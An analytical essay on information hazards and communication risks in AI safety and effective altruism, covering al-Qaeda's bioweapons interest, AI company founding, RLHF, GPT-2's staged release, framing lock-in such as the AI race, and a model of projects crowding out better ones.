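The best-known case comes from a computer that al-Qaeda left behind in Afghanistan. In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led the group, wrote to a colleague about biological weapons. He said al-Qaeda had learned of such weapons only because "the enemy drew our attention to them" by constantly worrying aloud about how easy they were to make. The group started a weapons programme the following month, according to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the American military academy.

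Leitenberg (2009), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of Bioterrorism*, concluded that overheated American discussion of bioterrorism had specifically provoked al-Qaeda's programme. Al-Zawahiri's message is about as good as evidence of an attention hazard from a single document can be, because he was writing privately, had no obvious reason to credit his enemies with the idea, and acted within weeks.

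The fuller text makes the message harder to interpret. The sentence appears in al-Zawahiri's notes on a book he had been reading, in a list of important facts that he said the book emphasised. He may have been recording how his own group became interested, or partly repeating the book's argument. *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism* (Harmouch, 2025) traces the group's efforts to a longstanding ambition to acquire weapons of mass destruction, and reports that it had already paid for nuclear material in the 1990s. If so, the warnings may have pointed an existing ambition towards biology, which fits Bostrom's description of an attention hazard.

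The warnings may not have been true, either. Leitenberg complains that American officials made such weapons sound far easier to produce than they were. Exaggerating a danger and so attracting a terrorist group to it is reckless, but it isn't an information hazard by Bostrom's definition, which covers only true information. The lesson would then be to avoid exaggeration, which doesn't require secrecy.

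The programme achieved little on a budget of only $2,000 to $4,000. Leitenberg describes the work as incompetent and says it had barely moved past early speculation when allied troops raided its facilities in December 2001. Harmouch takes the group's wider weapons efforts much more seriously and attributes their failure to American military and intelligence pressure. On either account, the warnings helped start a dangerous programme, but it killed nobody.

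*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) cites the al-Qaeda case and an older one. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the 1925 Geneva Protocol, Japan took this as a sign that they considered the weapons useful, and went on to develop and use its own. These two cases are enough to show that attention hazards exist, but not how often warnings cause harm, because nobody has counted the warnings that inspired no one or led a government to fix a weakness in time.

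In both cases, the people who drew attention to the weapons were experienced, unlike the novices 80,000 Hours worries about. Diplomats negotiated the Geneva Protocol, and in the United States, senior officials and established experts were among those warning about the weapons. An official who draws attention to a weapon may also be more dangerous than a novice who does so, because adversaries have more reason to listen to an official.

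### What secrecy costs defenders

Secrecy can also do harm, as Lewis and colleagues show with a case from 2013. Researchers announced that they had found a new form of a dangerous toxin, but withheld its genetic sequence because they believed no existing antitoxin worked against it. This severely restricted the number of laboratories that could work on a treatment, and it delayed the correction of a mistake. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their results contradicted the original findings on both how different the toxin was and whether existing antitoxins worked.

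Openness has sometimes helped defenders directly. In 2001 an Australian team's paper on a mouse virus worried biosecurity experts because of what it implied about a related human disease. Some thought the paper should not have been published, but others thought it helped the field by showing that a vaccine alone might not be enough and by prompting work on drugs.

Lewis and colleagues suggest asking who would use the information. A few sophisticated adversaries probably know an easily discovered fact already, or soon will, so publishing it mostly helps defenders. Where there are many unsophisticated adversaries, most of them may be unable to discover even an easy fact on their own. They also advise judging a finding by how much it adds to what is widely available. If a dangerous project needs several pieces of knowledge, the hardest to discover is the most worth protecting.

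In AI, this reasoning leads to different conclusions for different audiences. A leading AI company is about as sophisticated as an audience can be, so it will probably rediscover any simple way to improve its models. A petty criminal who wants help with a computer virus is much less likely to find a working method alone.

### Did warnings help to found AI companies?

Critics say that some people drew the wrong lesson from warnings that AI might become immensely powerful and dangerous, and responded by building it. Those people were mostly trying to prevent the disaster.

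The evidence about DeepMind mostly concerns its funding. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded the company in London in 2010. The journalist Keach Hagey's *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (2025) describes how Yudkowsky inspired one of the founders and helped connect the company with Thiel, whose venture fund became an early investor. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, also invested after Yudkowsky's essays had persuaded him to worry about AI.

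But Yudkowsky at first wanted to hasten the "singularity", the point at which machines overtake human intelligence, and began warning about AI later. Some of his influence on the field therefore came from his early enthusiasm rather than from his warnings. Hassabis had also wanted to build AI since he was young, so he is unlikely to have got the idea from a warning.

The link is clearer for OpenAI, which Elon Musk and Sam Altman co-founded with others in December 2015. In 2014 Bostrom, who had defined attention hazards three years earlier, published *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of machines far more capable than people. Musk publicly recommended it that summer and said AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In a February 2015 blog post, Altman praised the book and called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

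Three months later Altman emailed Musk. He had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought almost certainly not. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Altman, Musk and others announced OpenAI in December 2015. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

The email is useful evidence because Altman wrote it privately, before there was a company to defend. It also shows how a warning can backfire without reaching anyone malicious. Altman accepted that AI was dangerous but concluded that the right people should build it. However, he was writing to Musk, a very rich man known to fear AI, and may have chosen the argument most likely to win his support.

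Altman made the claim himself on Twitter in February 2023. He wrote that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. He also wrote that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. People quote this statement most often, but it is weaker evidence than the email because it was at least partly a taunt. Yudkowsky was by then one of OpenAI's fiercest critics, and Altman was telling him that he had caused what he most feared. In the same message, Altman suggested that Yudkowsky might one day deserve a Nobel Peace Prize for his contribution.

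Concern about AI safety gave Anthropic's founders a reason to start a separate company and helped them find investors. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021, saying that research on making AI safe required access to the most advanced models. Tallinn led the company's first large funding round, of $124 million, and Sam Bankman-Fried led the next, of $580 million. But many of the founders already built large AI models for a living, so they didn't need a warning to draw their attention to the subject.

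### Inspiration and what would have happened anyway

These statements and emails show that warnings influenced the founders, but they don't rule out that someone would have built similar companies without the warnings, and that question matters more for judging the harm.

Altman's recollections suggest that few others would have founded OpenAI when he did. In an interview reported by Fortune (2025), he said it was "impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014" and that people were afraid to talk to him because he wanted to start an AGI effort. If so, a small group who took the idea seriously could have had a large influence. But founders tend to remember their early days as lonely, and large companies were already spending heavily on AI. Facebook had set up a research laboratory in 2013, and Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer,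 the design on which OpenAI based its GPT models.

The warnings probably affected who built the leading systems, and perhaps when, more than whether anybody built them. Suppose that without OpenAI, a product like ChatGPT would have appeared in late 2024 instead of late 2022. The harm would then be two years' less time to prepare, not everything OpenAI has done since it was founded. One would also have to subtract any safety research the new companies did that Google would not have done, and any preparation governments started early because ChatGPT alarmed them. Nobody has made a convincing estimate of any of these quantities.

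Critics of the warnings seldom count their effect on AI safety. Much of the field consists of people who read the same books and essays and went into research or policy. To call the warnings harmful overall, a critic also has to show that the faster development did more harm than these people's work did good.

### Did safety research speed up AI?

The other claimed channel is technical. A method that makes a model safer may also make it more useful, and companies will then build more such models. Paul Christiano has described two ways this could make alignment research, his own field, harmful. Companies might need alignment techniques before their models could have much effect on the world, or the techniques might encourage investment by raising hopes of profiting from AI safely.

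Most of the argument concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Christiano helped to develop. People compare two of a model's outputs and say which they prefer. Developers use many such comparisons to train a second model to predict people's choices, then adjust the original model to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used about 900 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task that is hard to write a scoring rule for.

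OpenAI later applied the method to language. In 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained with RLHF to those of GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). ChatGPT, which OpenAI also trained with RLHF, came out that November. It set off a surge in investment, and rival companies rushed to release their own products. A safety technique had apparently helped turn a research tool into a product that anyone could use.

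OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 suggest that RLHF did little for the model's underlying abilities. GPT-4 averaged 73.7 per cent on multiple-choice exam questions before RLHF and 74.0 per cent after it. If RLHF sped up AI development, it must have done so mainly by making models pleasant enough to sell, which brought in money to build larger ones.

Christiano defended RLHF research along these lines in January 2023. He argued that simpler methods, such as training a model to imitate good answers, worked nearly as well at the time, and that as RLHF became more valuable, it became more certain that somebody else would have developed it. He also thought withholding the technique would mostly have delayed the gains until companies discovered it.

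His critics could accept all of this about the technology and still object to the timing. A product that arrives a year early can start a race for investment a year early, even if all its techniques were bound to appear. Christiano is also not a neutral judge of his own work. But the critics have to explain why imitation or some other shortcut would not have produced a good enough chatbot at about the same time, and I know of no test that could now settle this.

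Similar worries have spread to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. In 2022, researchers working on an alternative to the transformer tested their designs on small tasks that drew on Anthropic's interpretability research. This is a fairly direct case of work meant to explain models helping people build them, but it helped only with testing, and the researchers might well have found other tests.

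### GPT-2 and what companies publish now

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 was an early attempt to treat the details of a model as an information hazard. In February 2019 the company announced a system that could write passable paragraphs on almost any subject. It released only a small version, saying that people might use the full one for fake news, impersonation or spam. It then released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, reporting that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

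The delay had limited effect because two graduate students at Brown University published their own replica of the full model in August. The delay also brought GPT-2 far more publicity than an ordinary release would have, much of it about an AI "too dangerous to release". If the main danger had been that propagandists would think of using text generators, the announcement would have made that more likely.

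The lack of misuse is weak evidence about whether the caution was justified. GPT-2 may have been too weak to be worth misusing, or the months of delay may have given others time to prepare. Propagandists and fraudsters did use later models, which wrote much better.

By 2026 the leading companies disclosed far less about how they built their models than OpenAI had in 2019. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size and training method, citing competition as well as safety, and the company's main rivals became similarly guarded. Most of the leading American companies now sell access to their best models without releasing the weights, the parameter values needed to run a copy. They publish long reports on safety tests and sometimes restrict a new model or its riskiest abilities to selected customers at first. Other developers, including several in China, release the weights of models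 that are nearly as capable.

Companies can publish or withhold work to hurt their competitors, which makes it hard to tell whether these choices reflect judgements about danger. The software developer Simon Willison quotes an October 2022 email, disclosed in Musk's lawsuit, in which Altman told OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run at home. He wanted to do this partly to discourage others from releasing similar models and to make it harder for new efforts to raise money.

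For AI, the evidence for attention hazards is stronger than the evidence for hazards of detail. In a private email, a founder connected the fear of AI with the decision to build it, but no comparable document shows a company making progress that it would have missed without a safety paper. Rediscovery also weakens the case for hazards of detail more than the case for attention hazards, because thousands of capable people were looking for ways to improve language models in 2022, while few people in 2014 were thinking of founding a company to build AGI. By the same reasoning, the attention hazard has mostly passed. Investors will learn nothing new in 2026 from another warning that AI could be powerful, though which techniques people discuss may still matter.

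### Proposals to keep safety research private

Some people in AI safety want their colleagues to stop publishing ideas about AI altogether. One argument is that alignment has to succeed before anyone builds a superintelligent system, so a result is worth publishing only if it helps alignment more than it helps AI development in general. Its proponent thinks results almost never meet this condition, because far more people work on making AI capable than on aligning it, they have far more money, and almost any insight into how models work is useful to them.

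The proposal also covers ideas that are already public. If most developers know about a technique but few are thinking about it, another discussion could still prompt some of them to use it, and calling the technique dangerous only draws attention to its power. The proposal's proponent accepts that researchers have no good system for sharing such work privately, and advises them to keep their ideas to themselves until one exists.

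The usual reply is that a small field loses more by withholding its papers than a large industry gains from reading them. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 safety researchers and 100,000 AI developers each work 250 days a year, and that a paper saves one day for every safety researcher and for one developer in ten. The developers save ten times as many days in total, but that is only 0.04 per cent of their year's work, while the safety researchers save 0.4 per cent of theirs. If safety research has to finish before AI development does, these proportions matter more than the totals, and the paper should be published.

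The answer would change if the paper saved every industry developer two days, because the industry would then gain 0.8 per cent, twice as much as the safety field. The proponent of silence also suspects that safety researchers already have more of the ideas they need, and that a new paper would therefore save them less than a day. Both sides need to look at particular papers, because a general rule for or against publishing will be wrong for many of them.

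The calculation leaves out error correction, and the case of the withheld toxin sequence shows that losing it can be the greatest harm of secrecy. AI safety's one long trial of secrecy began in 2018, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, made it the default for new technical research. Two years later the institute reported that its leaders considered the new research directions largely a failure. Secrecy may not have been the reason, since most ambitious research fails, but it kept outsiders from pointing out mistakes along the way and from learning much from them afterwards.

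Lewis and colleagues offer a more usable criterion than a general ban, warning that information is particularly hazardous when it substitutes for another resource that limits a dangerous project. AI companies spend most heavily on computing power, so a safety team that happens to find a way to train the same model with half as much should think hard before publishing it. A paper showing that a popular safety test misses deceptive answers doesn't save anyone computing power, and other safety researchers need to know about the flaw to fix it.

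## Locking in poor framings

A message with no dangerous content can still cause trouble if people keep remembering a crude version of it. 80,000 Hours' main evidence for this kind of lock-in comes from its own history.

### Earning to give

In its early days 80,000 Hours promoted earning to give, especially through well-paid jobs in finance. It thought this was a good option but wasn't confident it was the best. The idea brought easy publicity, so the organisation led with it.

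In August 2014, 80,000 Hours staff went to an effective altruism conference in San Francisco and found that many people there saw them mainly as advocates of earning to give. According to 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes*, these were supposedly the people who knew the organisation best. In July 2015, its co-founder William MacAskill tried to correct the impression in 80,000 Hours' *Only a small proportion of people should earn to give long term*. He and three colleagues each estimated the share of altruistic graduates from good universities, open to any career, who should aim to earn to give in the long term. Their estimates ranged from 10 to 20 per cent.

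MacAskill denied that anyone had set out to mislead. 80,000 Hours had often used earning to give to illustrate its advice, and it had not objected when journalists wanted to write only about that. He regretted this because he hadn't realised how much more memorable the idea would be than the others. Years later, 80,000 Hours still reports that many people think earning to give is its top recommendation.

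This is good evidence that a public image can outlast the view behind it. The evidence of harm is thinner, since 80,000 Hours believes the association put off people who would otherwise have been interested but doesn't estimate how many. The image doesn't seem to have determined what the movement's members did. At one of its conferences soon after MacAskill's post, only about 10 per cent of attendees planned to earn to give in the long term, a smaller share than he had recommended.

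Whether the original emphasis was a mistake depends on how much money the movement has. One of MacAskill's reasons for the low figure was that a foundation was looking to spend several billion dollars over the next few decades. Another member replied that the right share was closer to 50 per cent, and possibly as high as 80. Ordinary donors became more valuable again when FTX collapsed in 2022 and its promised grants disappeared.

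80,000 Hours also helped to maintain its association with earning to give. Until FTX failed, its website presented Sam Bankman-Fried as a positive example of the strategy. A reader in 2021 could have concluded from the site itself, not just from old newspaper articles, that the organisation admired people who got rich to give the money away.

80,000 Hours says that its correction, a post playing down earning to give, "created a much stronger meme than we intended". In his 2018 talk, Max Dalton said that people had first reduced the advice to "everyone should go and earn to give" and were now reducing it to "no one should". This could happen because regular readers hear every correction, even if they never had the misconception, while someone who reads about effective altruism once a year hears none.

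80,000 Hours was therefore more cautious when a similar problem arose with AI. In early 2020 a staff member informally polled several committed members of the movement. They thought 80,000 Hours rated AI careers, relative to its other priorities for the long-term future, two to five times as highly as its staff did. The organisation responded by publishing broader lists of careers and problems and giving a sceptic time on its podcast, rather than announcing that most people should not work on AI. By July 2022 it thought its recent articles were more likely to understate its concern about AI. Readers' impressions can change more slowly than articles, but 80,000 Hours was not locked in to what it had published, because it changed its emphasis within a few years.

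### Why early choices last

80,000 Hours gives several reasons why early choices persist. One is that most people who hear of an organisation pay it very little attention, so they never come back for the corrected version. This applies only to people who have formed an impression. In early 2025 Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 American adults, and 12 per cent claimed to have heard of effective altruism. But 8 per cent also claimed to have heard of "globally neutral advocacy", which the researchers had invented. Judging by how respondents explained effective altruism, only 1 to 2 per cent knew what it was.

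When the survey gave a short description of the movement to people who had not heard of it, 57 per cent responded positively and 7 per cent negatively. Most Americans could still get a good first impression. The problem is concentrated among the students, donors and journalists who heard about the movement early.

Journalists add to the problem because they draw on earlier journalists' work. In 2013 the Washington Post published a widely shared article by Dylan Matthews about people who earned to give. A supporter of 80,000 Hours complained that all the follow-up coverage left out a qualification the article had included. If later writers read those follow-ups instead of the original, they will leave it out too.

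Names are even harder to change, since everybody has to switch at about the same time. 80,000 Hours doubts that it could abandon the term "effective altruism" even if it wanted to. The term "artificial intelligence" has lasted since at least 1955, when the computer scientist John McCarthy and his colleagues used it in a research proposal. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) complained that the phrase encourages people to project humanlike qualities onto algorithms. Researchers who agree still use it, because nobody would find their work under another name. But this shows only that names last, since people can keep a name for decades while completely changing their minds about what it refers to.

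80,000 Hours also argues that an organisation attracts people who agree with its stated beliefs, who then make those beliefs harder to change. This is plausible for a campaign group with a single demand, but less so for earning to give, since few of the conference's attendees had chosen that path. The remaining reason is inertia, because managers find it hard to fire colleagues or abandon a strategy, even when they know it is a bad one.

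In *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*, Kerry Vaughan, who worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism, offered an explanation for why the version that lasts would be a poor one. He compared the movement's message to a whisper that children pass along a line until it comes out garbled. Effective altruism consists of many connected ideas, and some ways of spreading them remove depth, nuance or both. MacAskill had written a 15-page philosophy paper on earning to give, but newspapers turned the idea into headlines such as "Join Wall Street. Save the world."

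Vaughan judged a method of communication by how many ideas it can cover, how much nuance it allows, whether the setting makes people willing to change their minds, and whether the speaker gets feedback. A long conversation does well on all four criteria, while a political argument on Twitter fails them all. He also drew on a model by Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher in the movement, which separates how much people know about an idea from how much they like it. Publicity that makes people more aware of an idea without making them like it more may win some supporters now but leave fewer people willing to join later. For these reasons, the Centre shifted its efforts from the mass media to books, podcasts and conferences.

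*Revisiting EA's media policy* objects that Vaughan supported his case with only a few general anecdotes, and that avoiding journalists has left the movement with a high proportion of negative coverage. The second claim is hard to test, because journalists may write critical articles whether or not the movement talks to them. Still, if first impressions last, an organisation that declines an interview leaves others to shape how people first see it. Vaughan's model also puts too much of the blame on journalists. They simplified earning to give, but by MacAskill's own account 80,000 Hours had led with the simple version.

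### Songs that stay popular and arguments that fade

A crude version of an idea does lasting harm only if people don't soon forget it. Two groups of experiments are relevant to this, and their results seem at first to conflict.

Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published the best-known test of early advantage in 2006. They built a website where more than 14,000 people, many of them teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others also saw how many times earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this second group among eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero.

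The winning songs differed between worlds, so quality alone did not decide the outcome. One song that came 26th among the visitors who chose independently finished first in one world and 40th in another. The worlds had the same songs and the same kind of listeners, so the most likely cause was chance differences in the first downloads, which later visitors copied. Popularity was also more unequal when people could see the download counts, and most unequal when the site listed the songs in order of downloads. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well.

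In 2008 Salganik and Watts went further. They inverted the rankings, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular, and then let new visitors continue. Most songs tended to keep their false popularity, but the very best recovered over time.

Dennis Chong and James Druckman's experiments on political arguments suggest that first impressions wear off. A framing effect occurs when people's opinions change because a speaker emphasises one side of an issue, for example by presenting a hate group's rally as a matter of free speech or of public safety. In 2007, they reported that equally strong arguments from opposite sides tended to cancel out when people heard both. A weak argument did little against a strong one, even when people heard the weak one more often.

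In 2010 they reported what happens when the opposing messages arrive days or weeks apart, using disputes over urban growth and the Patriot Act, an American counter-terrorism law. Most people gave more weight to the latest message because the effect of the earlier one had faded. But people who formed a judgement as they read, instead of reconstructing one later from memory, tended to stick to their first opinion and discount what came afterwards.

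The results differ because the music site showed every newcomer the running total, so chance choices by the first few listeners kept influencing people long after those listeners had left. Chong and Druckman's participants had only their own memories, and a message faded unless the researchers repeated it. The outcomes also differ, since a song's rank depends on what thousands of strangers do, while a framing effect is a change in one person's opinion.

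If this explanation is right, a poor framing lasts when new people keep encountering it, for example through old articles that turn up in every search, a misleading name, or an organisation that goes on publishing stories about its most famous donor. A single bad interview that nobody links to probably won't keep reaching new people. The framing also lasts among people who made up their minds at the time, which may be more true of a senator who has given speeches on the subject than of a voter. Neither set of experiments involved a social movement or ran for years, so they can suggest where to expect lock-in but not how strong it will be.

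### AI as a race between nations

One framing in AI policy presents AI development as a race, usually between the United States and China, in which the worst outcome is coming second. It has lasted for nearly a decade, and many safety researchers regard it as harmful. A government that accepts this framing will be reluctant to let safety rules slow its own companies.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned about this early in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, written in November 2017. They argued that talk of a race could do harm whether or not countries were really racing, because it gives developers a reason to cut corners on safety and governance and raises the risk of conflict. They also looked for other ways to describe the rush to build AI that would encourage cooperation. Race rhetoric spread even though the paper shared the best-paper award at its conference.

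Safety researchers had written about races before then. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled rival teams that skimp on precautions to finish first. But their model concerned development teams in general, and they meant it as a warning. The idea of a race between nations came from much more powerful sources. In July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and that September Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would rule the world.

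American security experts soon took up the language, though some had misgivings. In September 2018 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, promoted an article in Foreign Policy (2018) that described Beijing and Washington as "the current leaders in this race". Seven months later it promoted one in Foreign Affairs (2019) that argued the real danger was that perceiving a race would push everyone to deploy unsafe systems. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) had already concluded that an AI race "has long since established itself" in practice. In 2021 a government commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, warned that the United States could lose its lead to China. Chatham House (2023) listed the idea that AI development is a race as one of the entrenched assumptions shaping policy.

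Technology companies and investors then promoted the story of an AI race in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings, as described in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which is based on research that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in an essay against AI safety regulation that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, describes how firms and security officials used the race to resist rules on competition and privacy as well.

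Politicians repeated the argument. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) notes that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, had "Winning the Race" on its cover. The framing was still influential in the autumn of 2026, when *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) observed that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

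Safety advocates probably could not have prevented this by choosing their words more carefully. The Chinese plan, Putin's remark and the rivalry over computer chips did not depend on anything they wrote, and in 2017 the field was tiny. Some of them did use the word "race". *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) has a section called "AI Race", which argues that competition leads companies and countries to neglect safety. But it is hard to warn about competitive pressure without mentioning competition, and politicians who wanted a race did not need to get the idea from a safety paper.

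A few people from the safety world helped frame AI as a race with China. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's alignment team and before that for the FTX Future Fund, published a widely read essay arguing that the United States and its allies had to reach superintelligence before China. That November a congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also argued that democracies should keep a lead over China in AI and restrict its access to chips. Aschenbrenner and Amodei gave the framing some credibility with readers who took the dangers of AI seriously, and colleagues might have persuaded them to hold back. But by 2024 the framing was already conventional wisdom in Washington.

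It also isn't clear that the race framing of AI was locked in, meaning that it survived because it came first. It may have survived because companies that wanted fewer rules and officials who wanted bigger budgets had new reasons to repeat it every year. If so, a better first description of AI would not have kept it out for long. Opponents of the race framing would have had to make cooperation worth as much to those companies and officials as competition was.

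### Extinction risk as a distraction

Critics have accused safety advocates of spreading a poor framing themselves. In 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war as a risk of extinction. Many commentators answered that such talk distracts from the harm AI already does. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* makes this complaint, arguing that attention, resources and regulation increasingly go to hypothetical future systems, while protections for workers and limits on surveillance depend on inadequate laws.

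Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments in the United States and Britain, with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described its present effects on society such as bias, or emphasised its benefits. They then said how worried they were about various risks.

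Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned respondents much more than extinction did whatever they had read. Worry about immediate harms was high to begin with, so it had plenty of room to fall if such headlines displaced other worries. Hoes and Gilardi also registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to search the data for a convenient result.

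The experiments count against the critics' argument only as it applies to the public. Readers can worry about two things at once, but legislative committees have limited time and foundations have limited budgets. An official who spends a month on tests for dangerous models can't spend it on discrimination in hiring. Hoes and Gilardi also measured opinions after people had read a few headlines. Chong and Druckman's work suggests that such effects soon fade, but years of coverage might have a different effect.

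Policymakers' behaviour is harder to interpret. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Noema's article criticises for its priorities, dealt with dangerous future models but also covered civil rights, competition, labour and discrimination. The European Union's AI Act likewise regulates both hiring software and the most capable general models. Governments can therefore address present harms and future risks at the same time. Showing that talk of extinction led them to do less about present harms would require comparing them with governments that heard less of it, and no convincing study of that kind exists.

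So the best available experiment counts against this alleged harm, at least among the public. The accusation of distraction may have shaped the debate more than any actual distraction did. Many people first heard of AI safety through articles about whether it was a distraction, and if the reasons to expect lock-in are sound, advocates will have to keep answering that accusation.

### Keeping the choice open

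The usual precaution against lock-in is to put off decisions that are hard to undo. Stefan Schubert and Ben Garfinkel explained the reasoning in a 2017 post, *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value*. Option value is the benefit of being able to choose later, when one knows more. They gave two examples of hard-to-reverse decisions. One was making effective altruism explicitly political, which could produce the kind of partisan division that hampered climate policy. The other was letting the movement grow large, since it can't easily shrink again but can still grow later if it stays small. Schubert and Garfinkel argued that people who are very uncertain often have reason to delay or avoid such steps.

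Suppose a new slogan is equally likely to do 10 units of good or 6 units of harm, and nobody can withdraw it once the public has heard it. Using it now is worth 2 units on average. If a year of testing would reveal whether the slogan is harmful, the movement could drop it if so, and waiting would be worth 5 units on average.

This calculation assumes that the world stands still for a year. Suppose instead that somebody else may define the subject in the meantime, doing 4 units of harm and making the slogan useless, and that speaking first would have prevented this. If the chance of that is *q*, waiting is worth

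5(1 − *q*) − 4*q* = 5 − 9*q*.

Waiting is better than speaking only if this exceeds 2, which requires *q* to be below one third. For an obscure idea that nobody else is discussing, *q* may be close to zero. After the release of ChatGPT, when newspapers wanted explanations of AI, *q* was much higher, and anyone who stayed silent to keep their options open let other people choose the framing.

In its review of 2018, 80,000 Hours reported that whenever it wanted to write publicly about AI policy, it ran into difficult and controversial questions about how to frame the subject. Discussing them led to some progress, but it published less than it had expected. Governments and defence analysts did not wait for these questions to be resolved, and the race framing became established during those years. A few more articles from a careers website would hardly have changed that, but the episode shows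 that others may settle how a subject is framed while more careful people are still discussing it.

Delaying publicity is also useful only if people learn something from the wait. A group can test two slogans on a few hundred people in a week, and waiting another year after that may add little. It also can't learn everything in private. For example, 80,000 Hours found out how well earning to give would stick only by publicising it.

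Dalton uses "positive lock-in" for cases where the same mechanism does good, and his example was the safe development of AI. If the next person to speak publicly about it would have done a worse job, the first speaker has improved the direction of the whole field.

One possible case is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues published in 2016. It presented AI safety as preventing accidents in machine learning systems, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase because nobody told it not to. Many researchers who disliked talk of superintelligence could work on problems like these, and they continued to cite the paper for years. It had much less influence on the public's idea of AI safety, which by 2023 centred on extinction. This may be because framings last where people keep encountering them, and researchers see citations that newspaper readers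 never do.

Good first impressions can last too, so believing that first impressions last isn't always a reason for caution. It is a reason to hold back if a person would present the idea badly, but to speak soon if they would do it better than whoever is likely to speak next. To decide, they need to estimate how good their own message is, how soon others will speak, and how well those others will present the idea. People tend to overrate their own messages, so it would help to test the message on strangers first and ask them a week later what they remember.

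## Crowding out better-qualified people and better uses of money

Early entrants also shape a field by discouraging others from entering it. The lists warn that a useful project can do harm by getting in the way of a better one, but they don't distinguish between deterring the better project, taking its place and diverting resources from it.

An organization can deter others from starting a project just by announcing its own. 80,000 Hours says that announcing its research into how to do the most good with a career delayed anyone else in effective altruism from starting something similar. It also suspects it may discourage research into careers on other problems, such as global health. Probably Good, an adviser that covers a broader range of causes, did not launch until late 2020, about nine years after 80,000 Hours began. Some of that gap must reflect how small the movement was at first.

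Occupation means holding a role that only one organisation can easily fill, such as running a national group or speaking to officials on behalf of AI safety. The role can stay blocked even when everyone knows the team is mediocre, because the team still has the name, the mailing list and the contacts. Deterrence, by contrast, depends on what outsiders believe, so it should end once they learn that a project has stalled.

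A project that hires an engineer or accepts a grant takes them from wherever they would otherwise have gone, even if that was in a different area. 80,000 Hours thinks this danger is greater when a founder is an unusually good salesperson or exaggerates the project's impact, when donors and employees can't tell which projects are best, and when the resources would have gone to good use anyway. It advises founders to compare their results with what another project could have done with the same resources. Its readers in international development often compare projects with GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor people.

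In a 2018 talk with Jonas Vollmer, Max Dalton said that having to raise money and hire people offers some protection, because donors and recruits also consider whether the project is a good idea. Vollmer largely agreed but still worried about charismatic founders who win support they don't deserve. This safeguard doesn't stop a project from deterring others, since anyone can announce one without first persuading a donor.

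### How much better the displaced team must be

Suppose a project does *a* units of good a year and holds its role for *T* years. There is a probability *p* that it keeps out another team, which would have started after *d* years and done *b* units of good a year. If *T* is longer than *d*, the project's expected net effect is

N = aT − pb(T − d).

The project's own output is *aT*. The rest is the chance of displacing the other team multiplied by what that team would have done in the years it lost. A project that closes before the other team would have been ready does not displace that team.

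As an example with invented numbers, a training programme for AI safety researchers does 10 units of good a year for ten years, or 100 in total. Another team would have been ready after two years, and there is a 30 per cent chance that the programme keeps it out for the remaining eight. The expected loss is 2.4 times the other team's annual output, so the programme does net harm on average only if that team would have done more than about 42 units a year, over four times as much as the programme. If the chance of displacement is 50 per cent, the threshold falls to 25 units a year, or two and a half times as much.

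The table gives the break-even point for other cases. Each figure is how many times as much good the other team would have to do each year before the project does net harm.

| Chance of keeping the other team out | Other team ready at once | Ready after two years; project lasts ten | Ready after two years; project lasts three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 12.5 | 30 |
| 30% | 3.3 | 4.2 | 10 |
| 50% | 2 | 2.5 | 6 |
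| 80% | 1.25 | 1.6 | 3.75 |
| 100% | 1 | 1.25 | 3 |

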